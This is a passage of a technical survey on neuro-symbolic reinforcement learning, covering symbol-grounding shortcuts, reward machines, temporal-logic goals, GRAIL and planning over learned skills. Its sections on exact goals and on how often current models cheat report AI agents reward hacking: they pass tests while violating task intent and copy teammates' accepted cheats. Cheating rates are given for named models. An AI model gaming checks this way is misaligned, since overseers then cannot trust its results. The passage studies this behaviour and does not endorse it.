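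For example, a network might have to read handwritten digits when it is told only their sums. If its training examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, it can get both right by reading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading.

More examples don't always teach a network what a symbol means. Suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights, and red lights for pedestrians, will still stop in all the right places, so training it on every combination of the two won't reveal the mistake. If someone moves the network to an ambulance, with a new rule that allows it to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

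One can count the shortcuts in a small task. Let $g$ be the true concepts in an input, $\beta$ the rule that turns concepts into an output, and $\alpha$ a way of misreading the concepts. The misreading is a shortcut if

$$\beta(\alpha(g))=\beta(g)\quad\text{for every } g \text{ in training}$$

Suppose the concepts are two bits and the output is whether they differ. The network could read each of the four possible inputs as any of the four, which gives 4⁴ = 256 ways of reading them. To get the output right, it must read 00 and 11 each as either 00 or 11, and 01 and 10 each as either 01 or 10. That leaves 2⁴ = 16 ways, of which 15 are shortcuts. If the network has to read each bit separately with the same classifier, the only remaining shortcut is to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. If the output is the sum of the bits instead, that shortcut disappears too, because 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 are different.

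Four conditions therefore determine how many shortcuts there are, and each suggests a remedy.

| Condition | Remedy | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The rules treat different concepts alike | Add a rule or a second task that separates them | A suitable rule or task may not exist |
| Training covers few combinations of concepts | Add more varied examples | Useless if the rules themselves are symmetric |
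| Training scores only the output | Label some concepts, or make the network reconstruct the input from its concepts | Labels are expensive, and reconstruction prevents merged concepts but not swapped ones |
| The network can learn almost any reading | Process each object separately | The objects must be easy to separate |

For instance, training the car on the ambulance's rule as well would expose the confusion, because in an emergency a pedestrian and a red light require different actions. Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy, but a flexible network may still misread combinations that nobody labelled. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* lists ten remedies. Researchers had tried four of them, including labels, on real dashcam images, and none of the four prevented every shortcut.

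Even if nobody can remove the shortcuts, it may be possible to find out which concepts they affect. One method, bears, trains five to ten concept detectors and encourages them to disagree while still getting the output right. In the driving example, the detectors might agree about green lights but disagree about pedestrians and red lights, so a user would know not to trust those two concepts.

### Symbols learned with a reward machine

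A reward machine tracks an agent's progress through a task and determines its reward. In *Neural Reward Machines*, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024) studied agents that know the machine for their task but not what its symbols look like. In one of their grid worlds, cells may contain a pickaxe, a gem, a door or lava, and the agent sees only an image of the grid. The agent might have to visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order. The machine for this task has eight states, one for each possible set of items already visited.

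A classifier assigns each image a probability for each of five symbols, one per item and one for an empty cell. Suppose the agent hasn't visited anything yet, and the classifier gives the current image a 0.7 probability of "door" and 0.3 of "empty". The machine is then in the state "door visited" with probability 0.7 and in its starting state with probability 0.3, and it uses these probabilities to predict the reward. Training compares this prediction with the actual reward and adjusts the classifier to reduce the error. Meanwhile, the agent learns its policy from the image and the machine's probable state.

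If the agent got a reward only for finishing, a successful episode would show only that the last image contained one of the three required items, and an unsuccessful one would show nothing. Umili and colleagues therefore raised the reward with each step towards completion. The eight states still share only four reward levels, because visiting any one item earns the same as visiting any other.

The names "pickaxe", "lava" and "door" can therefore be assigned to those three items in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways without changing any reward. The gem and the empty cell don't affect the task, so the classifier can call each of them either "gem" or "empty", which allows 2 × 2 = 4 combinations. This means 6 × 4 = 24 of the 5⁵ = 3,125 ways of assigning names are consistent with every reward the agent could receive, and only one is correct. Umili and colleagues call such shortcuts *unremovable* because they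 depend on the task and not on the data. They wrote an algorithm that finds them about a thousand times faster than checking every assignment.

In tasks about visiting items, sometimes in a given order, an average of 27.3 assignments, including the correct one, fitted all possible rewards. When the tasks also included items to avoid, the average fell to 6. For example, if the agent must visit the pickaxe and then the door while avoiding the lava, those three items affect the reward differently, and only the gem and the empty cell remain interchangeable.

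The agents earned almost as much reward as agents that had the correct symbols from the start, and usually far more than recurrent networks that had no access to the machine. This shows that the machine is useful even when nobody has specified what its symbols look like. But the agents may not have learned the right names, since an agent that confuses the pickaxe with the door can still earn the maximum return on the task of visiting everything.

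This confusion matters when the agent gets another task with the same symbols, such as visiting only the door. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) trains the classifier on many tasks, written in a logic for statements about time, and reports that this reduces the problem of sparse rewards. Varied tasks should also allow fewer shortcuts, because an assignment of names has to fit every task.

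### GRAIL: definitions from a language model

*GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler et al., 2026) adds another source of information: what a language model has learned about the meaning of each word. It keeps BlendRL's combination of weighted rules and a neural policy but learns the valuation functions for its spatial predicates, because a single definition of each predicate wouldn't suit every game. In Kangaroo, being left of a ladder is useful only if the player is on the same platform. In Seaquest, a diver can be to the right at any depth, and in Skiing, the player has to steer towards the gap between two flags before reaching them.

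Each valuation function is a small neural network. Its inputs are the horizontal and vertical distances between two objects, divided by the width and height of the screen. Because the network receives only relative positions, `left_of` can't depend directly on where in the scene the two objects are.

Before training, a language model (Claude 4 Sonnet or GPT-4o) writes a short Python function that defines each predicate. During training, GRAIL compares the learned function with this definition at 49 × 49 = 2,401 relative positions. If the definition gives a truth value of $g$ and the learned function gives $v$, the penalty at that position is

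$$-\big[\,g\ln v+(1-g)\ln(1-v)\,\big]$$

Suppose the player is clearly to the left of the ladder, so that $g$ is 1. A learned value of 0.8 costs 0.22, while a value of 0.1, which might result from confusing left with right, costs 2.30. The average penalty $L_{\text{align}}$ is added to BlendRL's usual training loss:

$$L=L_{\text{BlendRL}}+\Big(1-\kappa\frac{t}{T}\Big)\,c\,L_{\text{align}}$$

Here $t$ is the current training step out of $T$, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\kappa$ = 1 the penalty falls to zero by the end of training, and with $\kappa$ = 0 it stays constant. The definitions are thus a starting point that experience can override.

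The agent can't learn which rules are useful until it has learned what their predicates mean, and it learns those meanings only through the rules, so training has two stages. In the first stage, the researchers turn off the neural policy, remove all enemies, fix the rules' weights and reward only major achievements, such as reaching the joey in Kangaroo. In the second, they freeze the learned meanings, restore the enemies and train the neural policy and the blending from scratch.

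The table gives average returns in the simplified games, with standard deviations across three training runs in brackets. All the agents except the neural one use logical rules.

| Agent | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 1045 (577) | 453 (93) |
| Learned meanings, no penalty | 1280 (372) | 953 (14) |
| GPT-4o's definitions, unchanged | 1112 (40) | 783 (63) |
| Claude's definitions, unchanged | 910 (63) | 559 (46) |
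| GRAIL with GPT-4o | 3540 (131) | 874 (40) |
| GRAIL with Claude | 3625 (36) | 981 (162) |
| Expert definitions | 3683 (29) | 983 (93) |

In Kangaroo, replacing Claude's definitions with the versions GRAIL learned quadrupled the return. No one could predict this difference from the text of the rules alone. The language models' definitions were sensible but didn't fit the game. GPT-4o's `left_of` covered almost the full width of each platform but too little height, while Claude's covered almost the full height but cut off sharply with horizontal distance. GRAIL learned horizontal bands that followed the platforms.

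The results without the penalty are harder to interpret. In Kangaroo, the agent probably scored low because it failed to learn useful meanings from a rare reward, and the definitions gave it a better place to start. A harmless change of names is a less likely explanation, since swapping "left" and "right" under fixed rules should lower the return. In Seaquest, learning without the penalty worked nearly as well as GRAIL with Claude and better than GRAIL with GPT-4o. In Skiing, GRAIL improved on Claude's definitions (−5021 against −5388) but did slightly worse than GPT-4o's (−5253 against −5171). The researchers also tried four penalty strengths and reported the best result, which favours GRAIL somewhat.

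In the full version of Kangaroo, GRAIL with Claude had the highest return of any agent, 8155, but reached the joey only 0.79 times per episode, compared with 3.48 for the agent with expert definitions. In Seaquest, by contrast, the agent with expert definitions had the highest return, 4706, but never rescued all six divers, while GRAIL with GPT-4o did so 1.05 times per episode.

The Kangaroo result is surprising because GRAIL had matched the expert definitions on both return and goals in the simplified game. Small differences in meaning may have mattered more once the monkeys were back in the game. But the neural policy was also new, and it could earn points by fighting the monkeys. In training, finishing a level counted for 20 points and every other reward for 1, so twenty small rewards were worth as much as finishing a level. With three runs per agent, the experiment can't separate these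 explanations.

Some of the meanings GRAIL learned were wrong. In some cases, `left_of` for one ladder was high when the player was beside a ladder on another platform. `on_ladder` was high when the player was near the top platform, even for ladders lower down. Shindo and colleagues attribute this to the large reward for reaching the top. If they are right, the predicate reflected both whether the player was on the ladder and how promising the player's position was, as a Q-value does. Such errors typically occurred when the penalty was too weak.

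GRAIL learns the meanings of predicates it is given, and a language model writes the rules that use them. A separate program reads the objects' positions from the game's memory, so the agent doesn't have to find them in the image. The experiments cover only the meanings of spatial relations between two objects, not of other predicates in the rules, such as whether the submarine's oxygen is low. They also don't systematically test what happens if the language model's definition is badly wrong.

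### When a predicate's meaning has drifted

A predicate can improve when its meaning changes. In GRAIL's experiments on Kangaroo, the agents reached more goals as their predicates moved away from the language model's definitions. An agent that learns `left_of` as "to the left and on the same platform" has a better predicate for the game, but a reader who takes the name literally will sometimes mispredict the agent's actions. A longer name for the predicate would largely fix this.

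The misplaced `on_ladder` is worse. Suppose a rule says `climb ← on_ladder(player, ladder)`, and the predicate has a value of 0.9 when the player stands on the top platform, far from the ladder. Someone reading the rule would expect the agent not to climb there, but the rule favours climbing. If the agent logs the rule as its reason, readers of the log will think it climbed because it was on a ladder. The rule did influence the action, but its English reading is false because the player was not on a ladder.

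Editing an agent's rules can turn a harmless error into a harmful one. In the corridor, the agent with swapped meanings and swapped weights plays well. A person who wants to keep it away from the pit might add `move_right ← left_of(pit, player)`, meaning that it should move right if the pit is to its left. Because the meanings are swapped, the new rule applies when the pit is to the right, and sends the agent towards it. Similarly, a formal proof that a car always stops when `pedestrian` is true does not show that the car stops for actual pedestrians if the predicate detects something else.

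People therefore need to check the predicates as well as the rules. This is fairly easy in GRAIL, because each spatial predicate depends on only two numbers, so its values can be drawn as a map of the screen. A predicate that takes a whole image as input can't be mapped this way, so someone has to test it on labelled examples, much as Harnad suggested. If the test shows that two predicates have swapped meanings, exchanging their names corrects the rules. If one predicate responds to both pedestrians and red lights, renaming it won't help, and the agent has to learn to distinguish them.

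## Goals and rewards stated in symbols

Predicates can also define what an agent should achieve. In most of the experiments so far, the reward was a number from a game or simulator, and the agent had no information about how a programmer calculated it. If the designer writes the goal in symbols, a person can check it before training starts and the agent can use its structure to learn faster. The policy can still be an ordinary neural network.

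### Reward machines

Someone has to program the reward anyway, so there is little reason to hide the program from the agent. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) develop this idea, which they first proposed in 2018. In their main example, a robot in an office building has to fetch coffee and deliver it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The reward machine for this task has two working states and an end state.

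| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet ($u_0$) | Robot reaches coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee yet ($u_0$) | Robot steps on decoration | End | 0 |
| Has coffee ($u_1$) | Robot reaches office | End | 1 |
| Has coffee ($u_1$) | Robot steps on decoration | End | 0 |

Any other event leaves the machine in its current state and pays nothing. Formally, a simple reward machine over a set of events $P$ is a tuple

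$$\langle U, u_0, F, \delta_u, \delta_r\rangle$$

Here $U$ is a finite set of states, $u_0$ is the starting state and $F$ is the set of end states. Given the current machine state and the events that have just occurred, $\delta_u$ gives the next machine state and $\delta_r$ gives the reward. A separate *labelling function* $L(s,a,s')$ detects which events occurred when the agent took action $a$ in state $s$ and arrived in $s'$. In the general version, each machine state has its own reward function, so the reward can also depend on details such as how much force a robot uses.

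Q-learning assumes that the reward is *Markovian*, meaning it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In the office example, the reward isn't Markovian if the state is just the robot's location. Stepping into the office earns 1 if the robot has already picked up coffee and 0 if it hasn't, although the location and the step are the same. A Q-table with a single entry for that step would mix the two cases. If the state is the pair $(s,u)$ of location and machine state, each case has its own entry and the reward is Markovian again. The state in the game with the key, the door and the pit included the key for the same reason.

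The machine's only memory is its current state. It can represent sequences, loops and conditions, but it can't keep a count that has no upper limit, such as how many times the robot has visited a room.

### Tasks that need memory

A designer cannot always avoid the machine by choosing better ordinary rewards. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no such reward can express certain tasks. They define a task as a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the task if all the acceptable policies earn the highest possible return and all other policies earn less.

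Suppose a robot walks back and forth between two rooms and presses a red or a green button in each. It may choose either colour in the first room, but must press the other colour in the second. Let $x$ stand for the rewards in the first room and $y$ for those in the second. Apart from a common factor, the four policies have these returns:

| First room, second room | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|
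| Red, green | yes | $x_{red}+\gamma y_{green}$ |
| Green, red | yes | $x_{green}+\gamma y_{red}$ |
| Red, red | no | $x_{red}+\gamma y_{red}$ |
| Green, green | no | $x_{green}+\gamma y_{green}$ |

The returns of the two acceptable policies have the same sum as those of the two unacceptable ones, so if both acceptable policies earn the highest return, both unacceptable ones must too. This holds for any choice of the four rewards, because the reward for pressing a button in the second room can't depend on which button the robot pressed in the first.

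Abel and colleagues give a similar example in which an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction but may choose which one. A reward machine can express both tasks, because it can have a separate state for each colour or direction and stop giving reward if the agent later chooses a different one. The proof therefore applies only to rewards without memory, not to all numerical rewards.

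Such tasks are not especially rare. When the researchers generated random tasks in environments with a handful of states and actions, some tasks were inexpressible under nearly all the conditions they tried, and this share grew as the acceptable policies became more different from each other. They also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but it needs a model of the environment. A task may also have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions for when a reward can express three further classes of task: those with several objectives, those that involve attitudes to risk, and modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

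### Learning several lessons from one step

A reward machine also lets an agent learn more from each step. Suppose the robot walks into the office without coffee. It earns nothing, and ordinary Q-learning would record only that. But the machine also determines what the same step would have earned if the robot had been carrying coffee. A method called CRM (counterfactual experiences for reward machines) therefore creates one experience for every machine state $\bar u$:

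$$\big(s,\ \bar u,\ a,\ \delta_r(\bar u, L(s,a,s')),\ s',\ \delta_u(\bar u, L(s,a,s'))\big)$$

If every Q-value starts at 0 and the step size is 0.5, the entry for entering the office without coffee stays at 0, while the entry for entering it with coffee rises to 0.5. The robot therefore starts learning where to take coffee before it has found any. The extra experiences are accurate because carrying coffee doesn't change how the robot moves, and Q-learning with CRM still converges on the best policy.

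Toro Icarte and colleagues compared CRM with standard algorithms that also received the machine's current state. Both kinds of agent therefore had information about their stage of the task, which made the comparison a fair test of the value of reusing experience. CRM learned much faster in the office and in a grid version of Minecraft, where the researchers describe Q-learning alone as hopeless. It also did best when a simulated cheetah-like robot had to run back and forth between two points, averaging nine laps per episode, while the standard algorithm still did no better than random after 30 million steps.

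A hierarchical method that learns a separate policy for each transition in the machine completed about six laps. The robot ran at full speed to each point and then overshot, because the policy for reaching a point did not account for what came next. But the method did better than CRM when the robot had to run past a series of markers and earned a large reward only at the last one. The experiences that CRM added rarely contained a reward, so the robot learned little from them. Reusing experience is most useful when a step that earns no reward at the current stage would have earned one at another stage.

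The machine can also supply intermediate rewards automatically. An algorithm treats the machine as a small task and, with a discount factor of 0.9, calculates that having coffee is worth 1 and not having it is worth 0.9. It then converts these values into extra rewards, including 0.09 for each step without coffee and 0.10 for each step with it. Strangely, the agent also gets 0.9 for stepping on a decoration before it has coffee.

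The extra rewards add exactly 0.9 to the return of every course of action, so they don't change the best policy or make breaking decorations a good idea. Wandering forever without coffee earns $0.09/(1-0.9) = 0.9$, and delivering the coffee earns 0.9 on top of its usual return. Someone who read the individual rewards without doing this sum would probably think the designer had made a mistake. In the experiments, the extra rewards helped CRM and Q-learning on the grids but not in the continuous tasks.

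### Machines written by language models

Writing a reward machine takes expertise, and a complicated task may need a large machine. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to generate the machine from a description and a picture of the task. GPT-4o also writes the Python code that detects the events and an English instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up the blue key". A second model criticises the drafts, and a person can approve or correct the result. The policy, a neural network, receives the current instruction as a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar instructions.

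In a 3D world based on Minecraft, the agent had to mine a diamond and received no ordinary reward until it did. The machine added rewards for collecting wood, stone and iron along the way. With these rewards, the agent consistently completed the task, while the same learning algorithm without the machine made almost no progress. On three difficult grid puzzles with keys and doors, only the agent with the machine learned anything.

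These results are averages over three runs, and the standard agents lacked GPT-4o's knowledge of how to break the task into stages. The experiments therefore show the value of good intermediate rewards more clearly than the value of putting those rewards in a machine. The English instructions also helped, since a single agent trained on up to ten tasks at once did best with both the instructions and the rewards. In one demonstration, it needed no further training to solve a new task made up of familiar steps.

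Creus Castanver and colleagues also had several open models write machines for 1,000 tasks. Larger models produced correct ones more often, although another language model judged correctness. Mistral-Small was better at writing the machine than at writing the code that detects its events. Errors in that code are easy to miss, because a diagram of the machine can look right even if the code reports "has key" at the wrong moment.

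### When the agent can't be sure what happened

A robot with cameras can't always tell whether an event has occurred, even if its detector has learned roughly the right meaning. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) gives the example of a robot that has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. The robot can't reliably distinguish gold from iron pyrite, so it can only estimate the probability that each cell contains gold.

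The simplest method treats any probability of at least 50 percent as a yes. One nearby cell contains pyrite, but the robot gives it a 60 percent chance of containing gold. With this method the robot often digs there and goes straight to the depot with nothing of value.

A seemingly better method keeps a probability for each machine state and updates it after every dig. Suppose the robot digs in a cell that has a 30 percent chance of containing gold. After $k$ digs, the method calculates the probability of having found some as

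$$1-0.7^k$$

Treating each dig as an independent chance gives a 30 percent probability of having found gold after one dig, 51 percent after two and 97 percent after ten. But the cell either contains gold or doesn't, so digging again should leave the probability at 30 percent. In the experiment, the robot dug repeatedly in the same cell. In another task, an agent that was supposed to clean a kitchen often stayed in the entrance hall while its estimate of the probability that the chores were done kept rising.

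Li and colleagues address this problem by training a model to predict the machine state from the whole history, so that it can learn when two observations are really the same piece of evidence. Agents with this model did about as well as agents with perfect event detectors. However, the model needs labelled examples from the particular task, and some important events may be too rare to supply many. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) learn the machine itself from unreliable event labels. Their agents performed about as well as agents with handwritten machines.

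### Temporal logic and the limits of learning

Linear temporal logic offers a more compact way to write many of the same goals. It adds operators for time to ordinary logic, including F for "eventually" and G for "always". Two formulas cover the office task:

`F (coffee ∧ F office)`

`G ¬decoration`

The first requires the robot to reach the coffee and, at the same time or later, the office. The second requires it never to step on a decoration. The agent tries to maximise the probability that both are true, so the designer doesn't have to decide how many points to deduct for a broken decoration. Programs can translate many formulas of this kind into reward machines, and designers can also use the formulas to block actions that would break a rule.

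Both formulas are difficult to learn from because neither has a deadline. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that an algorithm can guarantee near-optimal behaviour in every environment after a reasonable number of steps only if the formula can always be judged true or false within some fixed number of steps. "Reach the office within 100 steps" meets this condition, but "eventually reach the office" does not.

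To see why, imagine an agent in front of two levers. Each time it pulls the right lever, it reaches its goal with probability $p$, and otherwise nothing happens. Each time it pulls the wrong lever, it falls into a trap with the same probability. During practice it can start again after either result, but until it has seen one of them it can only guess which lever is which. The chance that it has seen one after $N$ pulls is at most $1-(1-p)^N$. To choose wrongly no more than a fraction $\delta$ of the time, it needs at least

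$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2\delta)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

pulls. If $\delta$ is 0.1 and $p$ is one in a thousand, this is about 1,600 pulls. If $p$ is one in a million, it is about 1.6 million. Because the agent doesn't know $p$, it can never be sure that it has practised enough.

Ordinary discounted reward avoids the problem by giving distant success almost no value. With $p$ at one in a million and a discount factor of 0.9, the right lever has a value of only about 0.00001 times the reward for reaching the goal, so the agent loses almost nothing by choosing the wrong one. Under "eventually", success counts fully however long it takes, and choosing the wrong lever guarantees failure.

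The theorem concerns only guarantees, so agents may still learn such goals. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, existing algorithms found good policies with enough practice, but the amount needed rose sharply as $p$ fell. A designer can get a guarantee by adding a deadline or by knowing the smallest probability in the environment. Many algorithms instead pursue a slightly different goal. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes these goals as proxies that match the original formula only when certain settings reach a limit that they can't actually reach. It also reports that an early 2014 method for turning formulas into rewards was not entirely correct, as other researchers showed with counterexamples five years later.

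### Tests and proof checkers as rewards

Developers often train language models with rewards from a program that checks answers. For coding tasks, the checker may be a set of unit tests, each of which runs the model's code on one input and compares the result with the correct output. The model writes many solutions, and training makes the ones that pass more likely, so people don't have to judge each answer. Only the verdict is symbolic, so a person can read every test and still not know how the network arrives at its code.

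A program can pass the tests and still be wrong, because they cover only a limited number of inputs. A proof checker gives a much stronger guarantee. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a user writes a statement and a proof in formal notation, and a small program checks that each step follows. If the statement is about all whole numbers, an accepted proof covers all of them.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which the company described in *Nature* in 2025, uses Lean much as AlphaZero uses the rules of chess. Its training runs roughly as follows:

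1. A language model translates about a million mathematics problems from ordinary language into Lean, in many versions, which produces some 80 million formal statements.
2. A neural network suggests the next step of a proof and estimates how much work remains. A tree search uses these suggestions to try to prove or disprove each statement.
3. Lean carries out each step and returns whatever is left to prove. Every step costs one point, so shorter proofs earn a higher return.
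4. The network trains on the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepts, which improves its suggestions for the next round.

For very hard problems, AlphaProof also generates many variations of the problem and trains on them before it solves the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, taking up to several days of computation. Together with a separate system for geometry, it reached a silver-medal score.

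Translation mistakes do little harm during training, because a wrongly translated problem is still a valid exercise, and AlphaProof can also learn by disproving a false one. In the competition, a mistranslation would have led AlphaProof to solve the wrong problem, so experts translated the questions by hand.

### Exact goals that are the wrong goals

A checker can apply a goal correctly even if the goal isn't what its author intended. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers, because the result can't be negative. Someone thinking of ordinary subtraction might write "if $a - b = 0$, then $a = b$" as an obvious fact and find that Lean can disprove it.

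Formulas in temporal logic can go wrong in a similar way. A designer who wants a helpful office robot might write

`G (request → F coffee)`

A formula might require that whenever someone asks for coffee, the robot eventually gets it. A robot that delivers the coffee a year later satisfies this formula, and so does a robot that prevents anyone from asking. Adding a deadline would rule out the first robot but not the second, which the designer would have to anticipate in order to write a formula that excludes it.

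In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) defines *reward hacking* as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. By this definition, some of the coding agents that wrote robot policies for RHO were reward hacking. Researchers can't easily measure how common this is, because a program that could always recognise cheating would itself be a better checker. Human inspectors and language-model judges can both miss cheating. Efroni builds opportunities to cheat into the tasks so that software can automatically detect when an agent takes one.

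### How often current models cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. It covers 20 models and measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines its figures with others that InternetUA reported in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

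| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The rates vary greatly, even among models from one company, so frequent cheating doesn't seem to be an unavoidable result of current training methods. But even a rate of 0.8 percent would give a company that ran a million similar tasks about 8,000 results from cheating. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. This makes the scores harder to inflate, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to judge how closely the scenarios resemble real work.

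Cheating rates also depend heavily on the situation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When Vaid told them that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before the record contained any work. That instruction may have encouraged some of them to treat passing the tests as the real goal, but it can't explain the higher rate, 94 percent, among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat.

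Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34 percent of the agents who saw it still cheated. Agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem 70 percent of the time, even with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen only an empty record before. These agents picked up the behaviour from examples they had seen, without any change to their weights. Training can have a more lasting effect. According to InternetUA, Anthropic found in August 2026 that models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. If so, a gap between what a checker tests and what its author intended can affect a model's behaviour on tasks the checker never covered.

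## Symbolic plans over learned skills

A reward machine specifies the stages of a task, so whoever writes it has to know them in advance. A planning program can work out the stages if it has a description of what each of the agent's abilities requires and brings about. Neural networks then only have to learn the abilities, such as walking to a door without falling into a pit.

### Skills and operators

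A *skill*, often called an option, is a learned behaviour that lasts several steps. It consists of a set $I$ of states where the agent can start it, a policy $\pi$ that determines the actions while it runs, and a stopping condition $\beta(s)$, the probability that it ends on reaching state $s$.

An *operator* describes a skill in symbols. Its *preconditions* are the facts that must be true before the skill starts, and its *effects* are the facts that the skill makes true or false. Every other fact stays as it was. In the game with the key, the door and the pit, the operators might be these:

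| Operator | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fetch_key` | `lacks_key(player)` | `has_key(player)` | `lacks_key(player)`, `at_door(player)` |
| `go_to_door` | none | `at_door(player)` | none |
| `open_door` | `has_key(player)`, `at_door(player)` | `door_open` | none |

Suppose the agent stands at the door without the key. The shortest plan is to fetch the key, go back to the door and open it. A planning program finds this order by searching through the operators, which are usually written in a standard format called PDDL. The operators don't mention the pit, so the networks that carry out `fetch_key` and `go_to_door` have to avoid it.

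### SDRL: planning while the skills are still being learned

The planner's operators are useful only if the networks can learn the matching skills. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2018) built *SDRL*, a system that discovers which skills can be learned and avoids the rest when planning. They tested it on the first room of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player needs more than 200 moves to climb down ladders, pass a skull, pick up a key and carry it back to a door. The player earns 100 points for the key and 300 for the door, but none before reaching the key, so a deep Q-network often scores zero.

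An expert first writes rules about six places in the room, such as the lower left ladder and the key. These rules yield 13 possible subtasks, each of which takes the player from one place to another. The system then repeats four steps:

1. The planner proposes a sequence of subtasks with a higher estimated value than the previous plan. It gives untried subtasks a very high value, which encourages it to include them.
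2. Deep Q-learning trains a policy for each subtask in the plan, with a reward of 1 for completing the subtask and −1 for losing a life. A separate program checks completion, for example by testing whether the player's outline overlaps the key's.
3. A component called the meta-controller updates the value of each subtask. If the policy succeeded in fewer than 90 percent of its last 100 attempts, the subtask gets a penalty of 100.
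4. The planner receives the new values and looks for a better plan.

Over ten runs, the agent typically found a plan for reaching the key after about 500,000 steps and settled on the full score of 400 after about 1.5 million. An earlier hierarchical network, which also had subtasks based on objects, could not reliably reach 400 after 2.5 million. SDRL learned ten of the 13 subtasks at some point and used seven in its final plan. Its success rate on another subtask reached 90 percent and then fell back to zero because deep Q-learning was unstable, and the planner stopped using that subtask. The comparison favours SDRL because only it had the expert's rules about how the subtasks fit together.

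SDRL's planner has only one fixed goal, which is to find a more valuable plan. In a second experiment, a taxi could earn a fare for delivering a passenger and 10 points for collecting a coupon. When the fare had fallen from 50 points to 15, SDRL started to collect the coupon and ignore the passenger, while an otherwise similar planner whose explicit goal was to deliver the passenger continued to do that. SDRL earned more reward, but a taxi company might prefer the planner that still delivers passengers, and could get it by specifying that goal explicitly.

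### Why an agent's skills determine its symbols

Lyu and colleagues relied on an expert to choose the six places. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) showed in *From Skills to Symbols* that an agent's skills determine which symbols it needs.

They define a symbol as the name of a test that the agent can run on its current state, and hence of the set of states that pass the test. The purpose of the symbols is to determine whether a plan is *feasible*, meaning that the agent is certain to be able to carry out every skill in it. Let $Z$ be the set of states in which the agent might start. The *image* of $Z$ under a skill $o$ is the set of states in which the agent might end up:

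$$\mathrm{Im}(Z,o)=\{s' : P(s'\mid s,o)>0 \text{ for some } s \in Z\}$$

The agent can certainly begin skill $o_1$ if every state in $Z$ lies in that skill's start set $I_1$. It can certainly go on to $o_2$ if every state in which $o_1$ might leave it lies in $I_2$. So the plan is feasible if and only if

$$Z\subseteq I_1 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Im}(Z,o_1)\subseteq I_2$$

Suppose the grid has eight columns, and the skill of fetching the key always leaves the agent in column 4 or 5 with the key in hand. A second skill takes the key to the door and opens it. If this second skill works from any cell in columns 3 to 8, the plan is feasible. If the skill is reliable only from columns 5 to 8, and the agent sometimes walks into the pit when it starts from column 4, the plan is not feasible. The overlap in column 5 isn't enough, because the first skill may leave the agent in column 4.

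For a longer plan, the agent repeats the check for each skill, starting from the image of the previous one. It therefore needs a symbol for the start set of every skill and a way to compute symbols for the images. These are sufficient because the checks use nothing else, and necessary because the condition is "if and only if", so any correct method has to distinguish the same cases. In the example, the agent needs a symbol for "has the key and is in columns 5 to 8" but not for the colour of the door.

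This ties symbols to experience more firmly than learning predicates from reward does, because each symbol has its own test. It also means retraining a network can change what a symbol means. If the second skill learns to avoid the pit from column 4, its start set grows and its precondition covers more states. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a person could describe the set in words.

The method needs several assumptions:

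- **The agent already has its skills.** It must also be able to tell whether it can start each one from its current state. The theorem doesn't explain where good skills come from.
- **Images must be easy to describe.** If a skill sent every starting state to a different and arbitrary final state, the agent would need a separate entry for each. Konidaris and colleagues therefore assume that where a skill ends hardly depends on where it began, at least for the purpose of choosing the next skill. "Walk through the door you are facing" breaks this assumption, but one can split it into a separate skill for each door.
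- **Each skill must affect a known part of the state.** Picking up a cup changes the position of the cup but not whether the light is on. The image is then the skill's usual effects combined with whatever was already true of everything else.
- **The number of symbols must stay manageable.** In the worst case, it grows exponentially.

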